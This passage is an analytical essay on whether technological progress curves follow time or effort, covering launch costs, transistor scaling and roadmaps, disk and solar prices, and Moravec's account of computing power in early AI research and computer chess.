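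The jet record is the best evidence that the loss of Apollo funding was not the only reason the curve stopped. The United States kept spending heavily on military aircraft after the SR-71 set the record in 1976, yet no jet has beaten it. At such speeds, a jet burns a great deal of fuel, and friction with the air heats it severely. Air forces also came to value other qualities, such as being hard to detect on radar, so a lack of demand for more speed may have mattered as much as physics.

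Funding accounts well for the dates of the first satellite and the Moon landings, and for the retreat from the Moon. But no budget could have kept the upward-bending curve going, because physics limited it. Gallagher and Steinbruner's *Plausible Prospects* makes a similar point about military ambitions in space. It argues that physical laws limit what satellites can do even with "any plausible multiple of the current effort", although enthusiasts cite Apollo as proof that enough money and leadership can overcome any technical obstacle.

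Kelly's examples of lasting exponential progress all involve making things smaller, such as transistors and the spots that store data on a disk. A smaller transistor is faster and cheaper and uses less power, whereas larger or faster vehicles need more energy. Gordon Moore joked that if aircraft had improved like chips, an airliner would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes, but would be the size of a shoebox. Real airliners cannot shrink like that because they have to carry people. In a later post, The Technium's *Plateau of Progress*, Kelly accepts that top speed has levelled off and groups transport with solar power and batteries as energy technologies that improve much more slowly than information technologies.

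This explains the end of the speed curve better than it explains solar panels. The long record that Farmer and Lafond assembled shows that the price of solar panels was falling exponentially, although Kelly wrote that it was not. A technology that handles energy can still become steadily cheaper if its users want more units rather than larger or faster ones. Rockets also fit the explanation poorly, because their cost per kilogram of cargo fell as they grew.

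### Does the cost of reaching orbit follow time or the number of launches?

The cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit tests the two laws better than speed does, because it has not yet reached a physical limit. The rows below use different price years and methods, so small differences mean little. The first two figures come from *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021) and the next four from *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* (2021). The estimate for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket comes from *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023).

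| Date | Rocket | Cost per kilogram to low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Vanguard | $895,000 |
| 1960 | Delta E | $168,000 |
| 1969 | Saturn V, the Apollo rocket | $6,300 |
| 2002 | Titan 4B | $18,400 |
| 2002 | Delta 4 Heavy | $6,900 |
| 2016 | Falcon Heavy | $5,100 |
| About 2021 | Falcon 9 | $2,000 |

A more recent design study for data centres in orbit, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), uses $3,600, so the latest figures are uncertain by almost a factor of two.

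Between 1957 and 1969, the launch cost per kilogram fell by roughly a third each year. Much of that came from building larger rockets. In many industries, total cost grows only as about the 0.66 power of capacity, so a larger plant costs less per unit of capacity. Vanguard could lift about 10 kg and Saturn V 108 tonnes. If rockets followed the same rule, size alone would have cut the cost per kilogram about 23-fold, out of a total fall of about 130-fold. The cost figure for Saturn V also excludes the rocket's development, which taxpayers had already paid for.

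In the early 1970s, most experts expected the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit to fall to $2,200 within a few years and to between $400 and $600 by the 1980s, but the average stayed near $18,500 until about 2010. These four decades without progress clearly contradict the general form of Moore's law.

Wright's law also predicts launch costs poorly. The world made 5,510 space launches between 1957 and 2015, including 1,231 in the 1970s, the busiest decade. The total by 1969 must therefore have been below about 1,300, and it at least quadrupled by 2015. With the traditional 20% fall per doubling of total launches, costs should have dropped by at least 36%. They did not, possibly because many countries and companies flew many different rockets, so experience with one helped little with the others. NASA flew Saturn V only 13 times before retiring it. Weak demand also discouraged investment.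 The Space Review describes how satellite companies failed in the 1990s and left the launch industry with more capacity than it could sell.

The two laws fit the lifespans of probes to other worlds about equally well. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) reports that lifespans doubled about every seven years, with a typical error of 2.485 for a trend over time and 2.459 for one based on the number of craft. Some of the upward trend comes from the method, because the paper plots each probe by the date it stopped working. The first successful probe flew in 1959, so one that failed in 1965 could not have lasted more than about six years.

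The recent fall in launch costs followed a change of design. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch in 2015 and began reusing boosters in 2017. Reuse alone was not enough, since NASA's partly reusable Space Shuttle flew for thirty years without making launches cheap. SpaceX had both public and private money. NASA paid part of the cost of developing Falcon 9 and in 2008 ordered $1.6 billion of cargo flights, while SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the company's own spending on reuse at about $1 billion. *Internet of Spacecraft for Multi-planetary Defense and Prosperity* (2022) also credits the private capital flowing into the industry.

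Falcon 9 launches then rose from 7 in 2015 to 31 in 2021. Some of the correlation between launches and cost therefore probably exists because cheaper launches attracted more customers, including SpaceX's own satellite internet business, which is the effect Nordhaus warned about.

Forecasts for SpaceX's much larger Starship rocket depend on this demand continuing to grow. The 2023 study of in-space industry, which combined Wright's law with economies of scale, estimated that reaching $30 per kilogram in 30 years would take 436,000 tonnes of cargo a year. That is eight Starship launches a day, or about 600 times the yearly capacity of Falcon 9 in 2021. According to the 2025 design study, $200 per kilogram or less is plausible by the mid-2030s, but only if the mass launched keeps growing quickly. The study describes that growth as unlikely unless companies other than SpaceX also pay to launch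 very large groups of satellites.

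## Computer chips: a steady trend sustained by growing effort

The number of transistors on a chip has kept growing for much longer than the speed of vehicles has, and people who believe in underlying trends cite it most often. Gordon Moore, who then ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, made the original forecast by drawing a line through only five data points, for circuits developed between 1959 and 1964 (Computer History Museum, *1965*). *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) extended the trend by ten years, from about 64 components on a chip to 65,000.

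Moore counted the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, not the most that anyone could fit. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. Moore expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

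By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, half of what he had forecast, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. He then slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. He estimated that about half of the growth had come from smaller components and larger chips, and the rest from engineers using up the empty space between components, which he expected to run out. Component counts on processors have doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, while those on memory chips, which are simpler to design, doubled about every 18 months, so the trend is less uniform than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) found that praise for the law as a stable ruler for the industry seemed "curiously out of place" beside its actual performance.

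### Why smaller transistors were better in almost every way

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, splits the cost of a transistor into two factors:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing shrank the smallest feature on a chip by about 30%, so a transistor needed 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its former area. If a square centimetre costs the same to process, halving a transistor's area halves its cost. With a new generation every three years, the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year.

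Keeping the cost of a square centimetre of silicon steady took constant work. According to IEEE Spectrum, the share of chips that worked rose from around 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%, and manufacturers moved to larger silicon wafers, which let them process more chips at once. The machines that print patterns on the silicon became 100 times as expensive over 35 years, but also 100 times as fast.

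Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, for reasons that Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out in 1974. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives the current through a transistor as roughly proportional to

W·V²/(L·t)

Here W and L are the width and length of the transistor's channel, t is the thickness of its insulating layer and V is the voltage. If engineers shrink all four by 30%, the current also falls by 30%. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and together give off about the same heat. Each one also switches faster, because the charge it moves falls by more than the current does.

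The table shows what happens in this simple model when every dimension shrinks by 30%, with and without a matching cut in voltage:

| Quantity (previous generation = 1) | Voltage also falls by 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Current | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.43 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1.00 | 2.92 |
| Time to switch | 0.70 | 0.49 |

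In the first case, one switch takes 0.49 × 0.70 = 0.34 times as much energy as before, which is the cube of the reduction in size. In the late 1960s, Moore asked Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at Caltech, how far miniaturization could go. According to The Technium, Mead found that a chip's efficiency would improve with the cube of the reduction in scale, which is probably the same result.

These relationships are the best argument for the underlying-trend view. Spending cannot create them, and vehicles have no comparable relationships. But the equations do not include time. They show what engineers gain from the next 30% reduction, but engineers still have to work out how to achieve it.

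### Money, belief and the roadmap

Government money paid for the early progress in chips. The first integrated circuits cost much more than circuits wired by hand, and their only significant customers were NASA and the American military. Moore's 1965 article cites the Apollo programme as evidence that the new circuits were reliable.

Moore and Mead both attributed the later trend to human behavior. In 2005 Moore wrote that his law "is really about economics", and Mead called it a matter of "human belief". In their account, each firm expected its competitors to have the next generation ready on schedule, so it spent whatever it took to keep up. Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described managers who told a thousand engineers to double a processor's performance in 18 months or lose their jobs.

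A chip company cannot keep to such a schedule alone, because it needs new printing machines, materials and measuring instruments at the same time, and other firms make most of them. The American industry therefore began to write roadmaps. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, trace them to workshops that began in 1987 for SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers. In 1992, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas, with Moore as chairman, and set targets for the next 15 years. Features were to shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.35 in 1995, 0.25 in 1998, 0.18 in 2001, 0.12 in 2004 and 0.10 in 2007. The group also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, with 35% for printing the patterns and 25% for the metal layers and etching.

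When the group updated the roadmap in 1994, it assumed that Moore's law would continue for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the participants could not agree on how much slower a rate to assume, so they kept the old one. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore and his closest associates set up the roadmaps to control the direction and pace of innovation, because Intel depended on equipment and materials from other companies. On this account, the roadmap was a way for Intel to influence how other firms spent their research money.

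The coordination seems to have worked. In the mid-1990s new generations of chips began to arrive every two years instead of every three, and Flamm credits the coordination for this. Moore described the change in similar terms, saying, "We changed the slope." By Flamm's formula, the cost of a transistor falls by almost 30% a year at the two-year pace. Over ten years, that reduces the cost to about a thirtieth, compared with a tenth at the old pace.

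This case is harder to interpret than the wartime orders. Intel was two to three years behind the leading memory manufacturers around 1990 and had its own reason to hurry, and research budgets were growing throughout. Still, the slope changed soon after people set out to change it, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the underlying-trend view.

Belief and a published schedule were not enough to guarantee progress, though. The industry beat its 1992 targets, with Intel reaching 0.25 micrometres in 1997 and the industry reaching 0.13 by about 2002. It then missed other plans that were just as public. Manufacturers expected to print chips with extreme ultraviolet light as early as 2004, but were still waiting to do so in 2015. They also planned to move to 450-millimetre wafers, and had not done so by 2020. Moore once showed that simply extrapolating wafer size would give wafers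 nearly two metres across by 2000, but the industry stopped at 30 centimetres.

### How much research did each doubling take?

Bloom, Jones and their colleagues tried to measure the research effort behind the curve. They added up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers around the world, then divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Unlike a headcount, the measure includes spending on equipment, and dividing by income adjusts for rising salaries. If a budget grows from $20 million to $80 million while salaries grow from $20,000 to $80,000, for example, effort stays at 1,000 researchers.

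Measured this way, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues treat transistor counts as growing at a constant 35% a year, the continuously compounded rate for a doubling every two years. Since growth held steady, research productivity, or growth per researcher, fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level, an average decline of ln(18)/43 = 0.067, or about 7% a year.

The result depends a good deal on whose research counts:

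| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Each firm's research, weighted by the share of its patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| All research by specialist chip firms, and part of that by conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% |

The Intel figure is of little use because the company was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending. The other estimates all show a large increase.

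An 18-fold increase in researchers is also small compared with the growth in transistor counts. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before.

The research production function gives a rough idea of what would have happened if effort had stayed at its 1971 level. If growth is proportional to the number of researchers (λ = 1), β has to be 0.067/0.347 = 0.19 for growth to hold at 35% a year while effort grows at 6.7%. With constant effort, the equation then gives about 10 doublings by 2014 instead of 21.5, or about a thousandfold improvement instead of a three-million-fold one, and growth slows from 35% to 9% a year. The growth in effort therefore accounts for roughly half of the curve's height on a logarithmic plot. If λ is 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues also tried, constant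 effort gives about 11 doublings.

This calculation assumes that effort matters, so it cannot prove that it does. The research money was also partly a result of progress. Spencer and Seidel put the industry's sales growth at over 15% a year for several decades, and those sales paid for much of the research. Cheaper chips also gave engineers cheaper computers for designing the next generation. In this sense the industry is a good example of investors following a technology's promise, which fits easily with the weak form of the underlying-trend view.

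Kressel, in an essay for the OECD, largely accepts the evidence of Bloom and colleagues that doublings have become harder, but disputes that transistor counts are the right measure of progress. Much research now aims to save energy, for example. If so, the 18-fold figure includes effort that was not meant to increase density, and productivity has fallen less than it seems.

### Kurzweil's series and Kelly's argument

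In 2009, Kelly rejected the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. His main evidence was the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimates of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy from 1900 onwards. The estimates rise exponentially for 109 years across five kinds of machine: electromechanical calculators, relay-based machines, vacuum-tube computers, computers with separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Nobody in 1900 had a roadmap, and no single technology can explain a trend that spans all five.

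Kelly also pointed to other curves that began before anyone noticed. The density of magnetic storage started to grow exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the cost of reading DNA, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence that the cost was falling exponentially.

These examples refute the claim that belief in a curve creates it. They are much weaker evidence against the resource view, because people can spend heavily on a technology without having seen its curve. IBM, for example, was paying for disk research in 1956 whether or not anyone had plotted the results.

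The early part of Kurzweil's series is also doubtful evidence of one steady trend. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) examined much the same history and found a major break around the Second World War, with far faster progress afterwards. Governments began to pay for electronic computers around that time, to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. The timing fits the resource view, although vacuum tubes had also become good enough to use by then.

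Joining five technologies into one line is also a problem because a trend that can continue through any change of technology or measure is very hard to test. Kelly explains the long curve as a stack of S-shaped ones, with a new technology taking over whenever an old one levels off. He expects people to change the measure too, from transistors per chip to speed or number of connections, and writes that Moore's law, redefined this way, "will never end". The speed record would also look better if people could switch to measuring cost per passenger when planes stopped getting faster.

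Kelly's better argument compares technologies that had the same investors and engineers. By his figures, processor performance doubled every 21 months and the density of memory chips every 16. At those rates, performance grows 52-fold in ten years and density 181-fold. Companies had good reason to want faster progress in both, so the gap probably comes from the technologies themselves. IEEE Spectrum's explanation, that memory chips repeat one simple pattern and are easier to design, supports this.

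A story Moore told about a 1964 conference supports the same conclusion. One speaker predicted that a wafer would hold 250,000 logic gates in ten years, another that a finished wafer would cost $10, and a third that the industry would make 750 million gates a year. Together the forecasts implied that the whole industry would spend $30,000 a year on manufacturing. The two technical forecasts were about right, but the forecast of output was far too low. At least on that occasion, engineers predicted what the technology could do much better than they predicted demand for it.

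Kelly's position is close to the weak form of the underlying-trend view. He writes that "while Moore's Law is inevitable in its progression, its slope is not", and thinks the slope depends on factors such as the size of the economy and the number of engineers. He guesses that even a world run on Soviet lines would have found the same path, but more slowly. The Soviet Union made chips several years behind the United States, but it copied many American designs, so its record cannot show whether it would have found the path by itself.

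### Do patents measure effort?

Magee and others found that performance kept rising exponentially where patenting did not. This would be strong evidence that the slope does not depend on effort if patents measured effort well. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation between patents and research spending, but two quantities can be correlated without growing at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues cite an older literature on the fall in patents per dollar of research. If spending grows by 7% a year while patents per dollar fall by 7%, the number of patents hardly changes, and an analyst who relies on patents will conclude that effort was flat.

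A company's patents can become a poor measure of its most important work. Semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's total in its early years to 8% by 2010, though Intel was still one of the leading chipmakers.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with the model Magee developed with Basnet, in which the stock of inventive ideas grows exponentially, so the number of new ideas per year must too. If patent counts measure new ideas, the flat patent records contradict the model. If they don't, it is unclear why they should be a good measure of the effort that went into finding ideas. The chip industry is a useful check because Bloom and colleagues could measure spending there directly, and it rose steeply.

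### Disk storage: a company that chose its slope

Hard disks are a more direct test, because one company apparently decided how fast they should improve. According to Kelly, IBM raised the density of its disks by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991. It owned the important patents, and this pace let it keep its profit margins high. In the 1980s new competitors began to sell smaller disks that were less dense but improving much faster. In 1990 IBM's management ordered an improvement of 60% a year. The competitors responded by spending more on research, IBM did the same, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year.

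Density grows about ninefold in a decade at 25% a year and 110-fold at 60%. If the account is right, the steady growth rate over 35 years was due to a business decision at least as much as to a property of magnetic disks, and the technology could have improved faster all along.

Kelly does not cite a document for IBM's order, and the technology changed as well as the funding. IBM began selling disks with much more sensitive reading heads in the early 1990s, and in 1997 introduced a still better type that used a physical effect discovered only in 1988. An order to improve by 60% a year might have achieved little in 1970. Density also grew much more slowly after about 2010, which suggests a limit, although buyers were moving to flash memory by then, giving disk makers less reason to invest.

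Mark Kryder, who ran technology at the disk maker Seagate, guessed that the industry could double its rate of improvement with less than twice the research money. If he was right, research effort would have increasing returns, whereas most estimates show diminishing returns.

The cost curve for long-distance communication had a similar bend. Larry Roberts, who designed much of the early internet, calculated that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months before American deregulation, which he dated to about 1993, and every 12 months afterwards. But companies were also starting to send many colours of light through one optical fibre, so it is hard to separate the effect of deregulation from that of the new technology.

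### Solar cells since Kelly's objection

Kelly's final argument against self-fulfilling prophecy was that solar cells had no such curve. They are also made of silicon, and anyone who could halve their cost every two years would earn billions. He argued that if incentives were enough, solar prices would have been falling exponentially too.

The long price record shows that solar module prices were falling, but the trend was hard to see in 2009. Germany had passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed owners of solar panels about half a euro per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. Demand grew so fast that purified silicon ran short, and module prices barely fell for several years. Then new silicon plants opened and prices collapsed. A watt of capacity cost $0.82 in 2013 and about $0.10 in 2024 when bought from a Chinese factory, a fall of about 17% a year, compared with the earlier average of 10%.

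Mostly for environmental and industrial reasons, Germany, Japan, Spain and other countries subsidized solar power while it was still very expensive, which created the market. Chinese companies then built most of the factories, with help from local governments and state banks. According to the International Energy Agency's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022), China had invested over $50 billion in new capacity since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and its share of every main stage of manufacturing was more than 80%.

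Wright's law explains part of the recent fall. The world had installed about 140 gigawatts of solar capacity by the end of 2013 and about 2,200 by the end of 2024, a 16-fold increase. With the exponent of 0.38 that Lafond and colleagues estimated, prices should have dropped to about $0.29. They fell further, but some of the extra drop did not come from technical progress. Chinese firms had built too many factories, and many were selling at a loss in 2024.

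Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, wrote the cost of a solar module as a formula containing engineering quantities, such as the cell's efficiency, the amount and price of silicon, the size of the factory and the share of cells that work. They then calculated how much changes in each quantity contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Higher efficiency contributed most, at almost a quarter of the decline. For example, if a square metre of panel costs the same to make but converts 15% of sunlight instead of 10%, the cost per watt falls by a third.

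Next they assigned each change to a broader cause. Public and private research was the most important cause over the whole period. After 2001, economies of scale from larger factories were nearly as important, while learning by doing mattered less. They attributed about 60% of the total decline to policies that enlarged the market, mainly because a growing market led companies to do research and build bigger plants. Assigning changes to causes takes judgement, since a better production line may come from laboratory research or from experience on the factory floor. But all of these causes cost money, and much of that money would not have come without subsidies.

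Solar cells therefore support the resource view better than Kelly expected. His comparison with chips still partly holds, because even with this much spending, solar prices fell more slowly than transistor costs did in their best years. This is probably because solar cells have no equivalent of shrinking transistors. A silicon cell can turn at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and good commercial panels already reach about 24%. A panel also has to cover a large area to collect sunlight, whereas a transistor works just as well in half the space.

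### Chips in 2025 and 2026

The physical advantages of shrinking transistors began to disappear in the early 2000s. Below about 100 nanometres, current leaked through transistors even when they were off, and engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Shrinking at a fixed voltage nearly triples the heat per square centimetre, as shown in the right-hand column of the earlier table. Clock speeds had risen from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, but then levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz. Further spending has not restored anything close to the earlier rate of growth. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip.

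The cost per transistor kept falling for longer. In the decade before 2015, a square centimetre of silicon became about 10% more expensive to process each year, but a transistor's area shrank by about 25% a year, so the cost per transistor fell by about 17.5% a year (1 − 1.10 × 0.75 = 0.175).

The two-year cycle ended in 2014, according to Flamm. Intel then postponed its next generation of chips from 2016 to late 2017, as MIT Technology Review reported, and the industry gave up the roadmap that had guided it since the 1990s. Intel also suggested that silicon transistors could keep shrinking for only another five years, which was too pessimistic. Extreme ultraviolet printing finally entered large-scale production around 2019, and TSMC of Taiwan, the largest contract manufacturer, introduced new generations in 2020, late 2022 and late 2025.

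Each new generation of chips now brings much smaller gains than in the 1990s, when a new generation doubled density and raised speed by about 40%. TSMC says its 2025 "2-nanometre" generation is 10% to 15% faster at the same power, and a little over 15% denser, than the improved version of the previous generation. The name "2-nanometre" is only a label, since no part of the transistor that matters for density is that small.

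The largest chips have nevertheless kept close to Moore's old pace. Nvidia's main AI processor had 80 billion transistors in 2022, its successor had 208 billion in 2024, and the one Nvidia announced for 2026 has 336 billion, a doubling about every two years. But the 2024 processor joins two large pieces of silicon, each with only 30% more transistors than the whole 2022 chip. Buyers get more transistors largely by paying for more silicon, so the count can keep rising even while the cost of each transistor falls slowly.

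The slowdown came while companies and governments were spending more on chips, including about $50 billion that the United States set aside in 2022 for factories and research. The two-year cycle has not returned, even though engineers still have a plan to follow. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices & Systems*, a successor to the old roadmap, had a new edition in 2024 and an update in 2025.

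## AI research from 1960 to 1997: cheaper computers spread among more people

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that artificial intelligence researchers gained very little from cheaper chips for thirty years, even though they ran their experiments on computers. Between the 1960s and 1990 the price of a given amount of computing fell about ten-thousandfold, but a typical AI program still ran on a computer of much the same speed, because the field had used the savings to buy more machines instead of faster ones. If Moravec was right, one of the steepest progress curves in history did little for AI until computers were so cheap that the field could not spread its money over any more machines.

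### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In the late 1950s a few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which reached a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Defence agencies paid generously after Sputnik, but later groups had less to spend on each computer and bought models that were far cheaper and about equally fast. The figures below come mostly from a book chapter, Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998):

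| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Price | Speed (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Supercomputer | $10 million | Under 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1993 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | 10 |
| 1995 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | 30 |
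| 1997 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | Over 100 |

A computer's speed equals its price times the number of MIPS that a dollar buys. Between the mid-1960s and 1990, the price of the computers used in AI research fell 10,000-fold while MIPS per dollar rose by about as much, so their speed hardly changed. After 1990 the price levelled off, since a researcher can hardly use less than one cheap personal computer. Improvements in chips then made each computer faster, with speed doubling about every year.

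Moravec linked the extra speed to a burst of results. A robot needs about 1 MIPS to follow a white line and about 100 to follow a road. In the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room, but by the late 1990s they were driving across the country. With around 10 MIPS, programs became good at reading printed text, and with 100 they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 the program Sphinx II recognized several thousand words from any English speaker, using a 15-MIPS workstation and special circuits that added another 100 MIPS. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so at 1 MIPS the proof would have taken almost five years.

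Computers much faster than those running ordinary AI programs existed throughout this period. By Moravec's figures, a supercomputer in 1990 ran at about 1,000 MIPS. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of Moravec's chart, shows ordinary AI programs reaching that speed in 2000.

The round numbers overstate the stall. Moravec also wrote that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s, and in 1992 he had a 20-MIPS workstation on his desk. Many people shared each PDP-10, but a Sun-3 usually had one user, so computing per researcher rose even while machine speed did not. Total computing in AI also rose with the number of machines. Whether the field wasted its gains therefore depends on how much AI research benefits from more people and more experiments.

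### Chess kept the fastest machines

Moravec's main exception was computer chess. A winning chess machine brought its maker millions of dollars' worth of free advertising, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess programs at various times. Some programs ran on new supercomputers that manufacturers were testing before shipping them to nuclear weapons laboratories.

Alex Bernstein wrote the first full chess program at IBM in the late 1950s. In Moravec's words, it "played atrociously". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, using chips designed for chess. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3.2 trillion instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS. A typical AI program then ran on a few hundred MIPS. According to Coding Horror's *Chess*,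 the speed of Deep Blue and its predecessors doubled every year, from 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997. For the first five of those years, other AI programs still ran on about 1 MIPS.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% in a long match, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. On Moravec's chart, the best programs rose from about 800 points in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the growth in their ratings as a straight line and finds no jump as large as ten years of normal progress.

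Chess programmers worked in the same decades as other AI researchers, and often in the same universities, but with much better computers. This makes the comparison useful, though it is far from a clean natural experiment because chess suits computers unusually well. A program can search through possible moves by brute force, and its programmers can tell from the results of games whether it has improved. Companies may have sponsored chess partly for that reason.

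Moravec suspected that oil companies were another exception, since they could afford the largest computers for analysing underground surveys. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) later found some support for this. At BP, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of wells that succeeded, after adjusting for easy wells running out. The effect varied widely between companies.

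### How much of the gain in chess came from hardware?

A faster computer lets a chess program look further ahead, but the number of positions multiplies with each extra move. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that a program needed about six times the speed to search one level deeper. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his program Belle against each other, changing only the depth of the search. One extra level raised the rating by about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Ten times the speed adds ln(10)/ln(6) = 1.29 levels, or about 257 points.

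Thompson and colleagues got nearly the same figure from the historical record. Across programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher. The computing power behind chess programs grew by 38% a year, close to the growth in transistor counts, so chess received roughly the full benefit of better chips. That growth alone would add 34 points a year (0.14 × 242, where 0.14 is the base-10 logarithm of 1.38), and ratings rose by 37.6. By this measure, computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings.

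This share is probably too high because programmers steadily improved their methods over the same decades, the same problem that affects tests of Wright's law. Ken Thompson's experiment avoids this problem, and it showed smaller gains above 2,000 points, where programs have been since about 1980. The operators of a Swedish rating list unintentionally provided another check in 2008, when they moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. At 242 points per tenfold increase, eight times the capacity should have added nearly 220 points, but the average program gained only 120, though programs may not have fully used the extra cores. Grace concluded that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess, with a wide margin of error.

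*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) attributes a much smaller share of the progress to hardware. The test matched Rebel 6, a leading chess program of the 1990s, against the modern program Stockfish 13, with both running on a modern computer. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which implies that it was about 941 rating points weaker. Stockfish is rated 3,630 on such a machine, so Rebel's rating there must be about 2,689, compared with 2,415 on a computer from 1994. A machine roughly 200 times as fast therefore added 274 points. That is 23% of the 1,215 points between Rebel in 1994 and Stockfish in 2020, and better software accounted for the other 77%.

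But hardware's share of the gain rises from about a quarter to about two thirds if the software changes first. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern program running on a 1994 home computer would have played at about Kasparov's level, a little over 2,800 points. New software on an old machine would then have added only about 400 of the 1,215 points, and the faster machine would have added the rest. This comparison is rough, because the ratings come from different lists and the two tests used different programs.

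Programmers design for the computers they expect people to use. Rebel's author wrote it for slow machines, and it makes poor use of fast ones, while Stockfish needs a fast machine to show most of its advantage. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, therefore proposed two experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). One measures how little computing the new program needs to match the old one, and the other measures how much the old program needs to match the new one. The length of the period also matters. hippke estimated that hardware contributed 30% to 50% of the gain between 2013 and 2021, when the machines and programs changed less.

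Better software may also depend on faster computers during development. Stockfish's developers ask volunteers to donate hours or days of computing time. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, plays better than any human even on old or cheap hardware. In principle, someone with the right program could have beaten Kasparov in 1994 without a supercomputer. This weakens the idea that computing power strictly limited computer chess, although programmers found these better methods only after they had much faster machines.

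### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer set the pace of AI progress in Moravec's argument. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it was the largest computer that any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show how fast that computer had been between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a supercomputer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

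Moravec replied that such machines were much less useful than their specifications suggested. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop computer. The processors spent too much time passing data to one another. Specialized computers usually took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary ones were just as fast and cost less. He also said that AI research had never had enough money for a real supercomputer.

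Many researchers did not think they needed faster computers. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, believed existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

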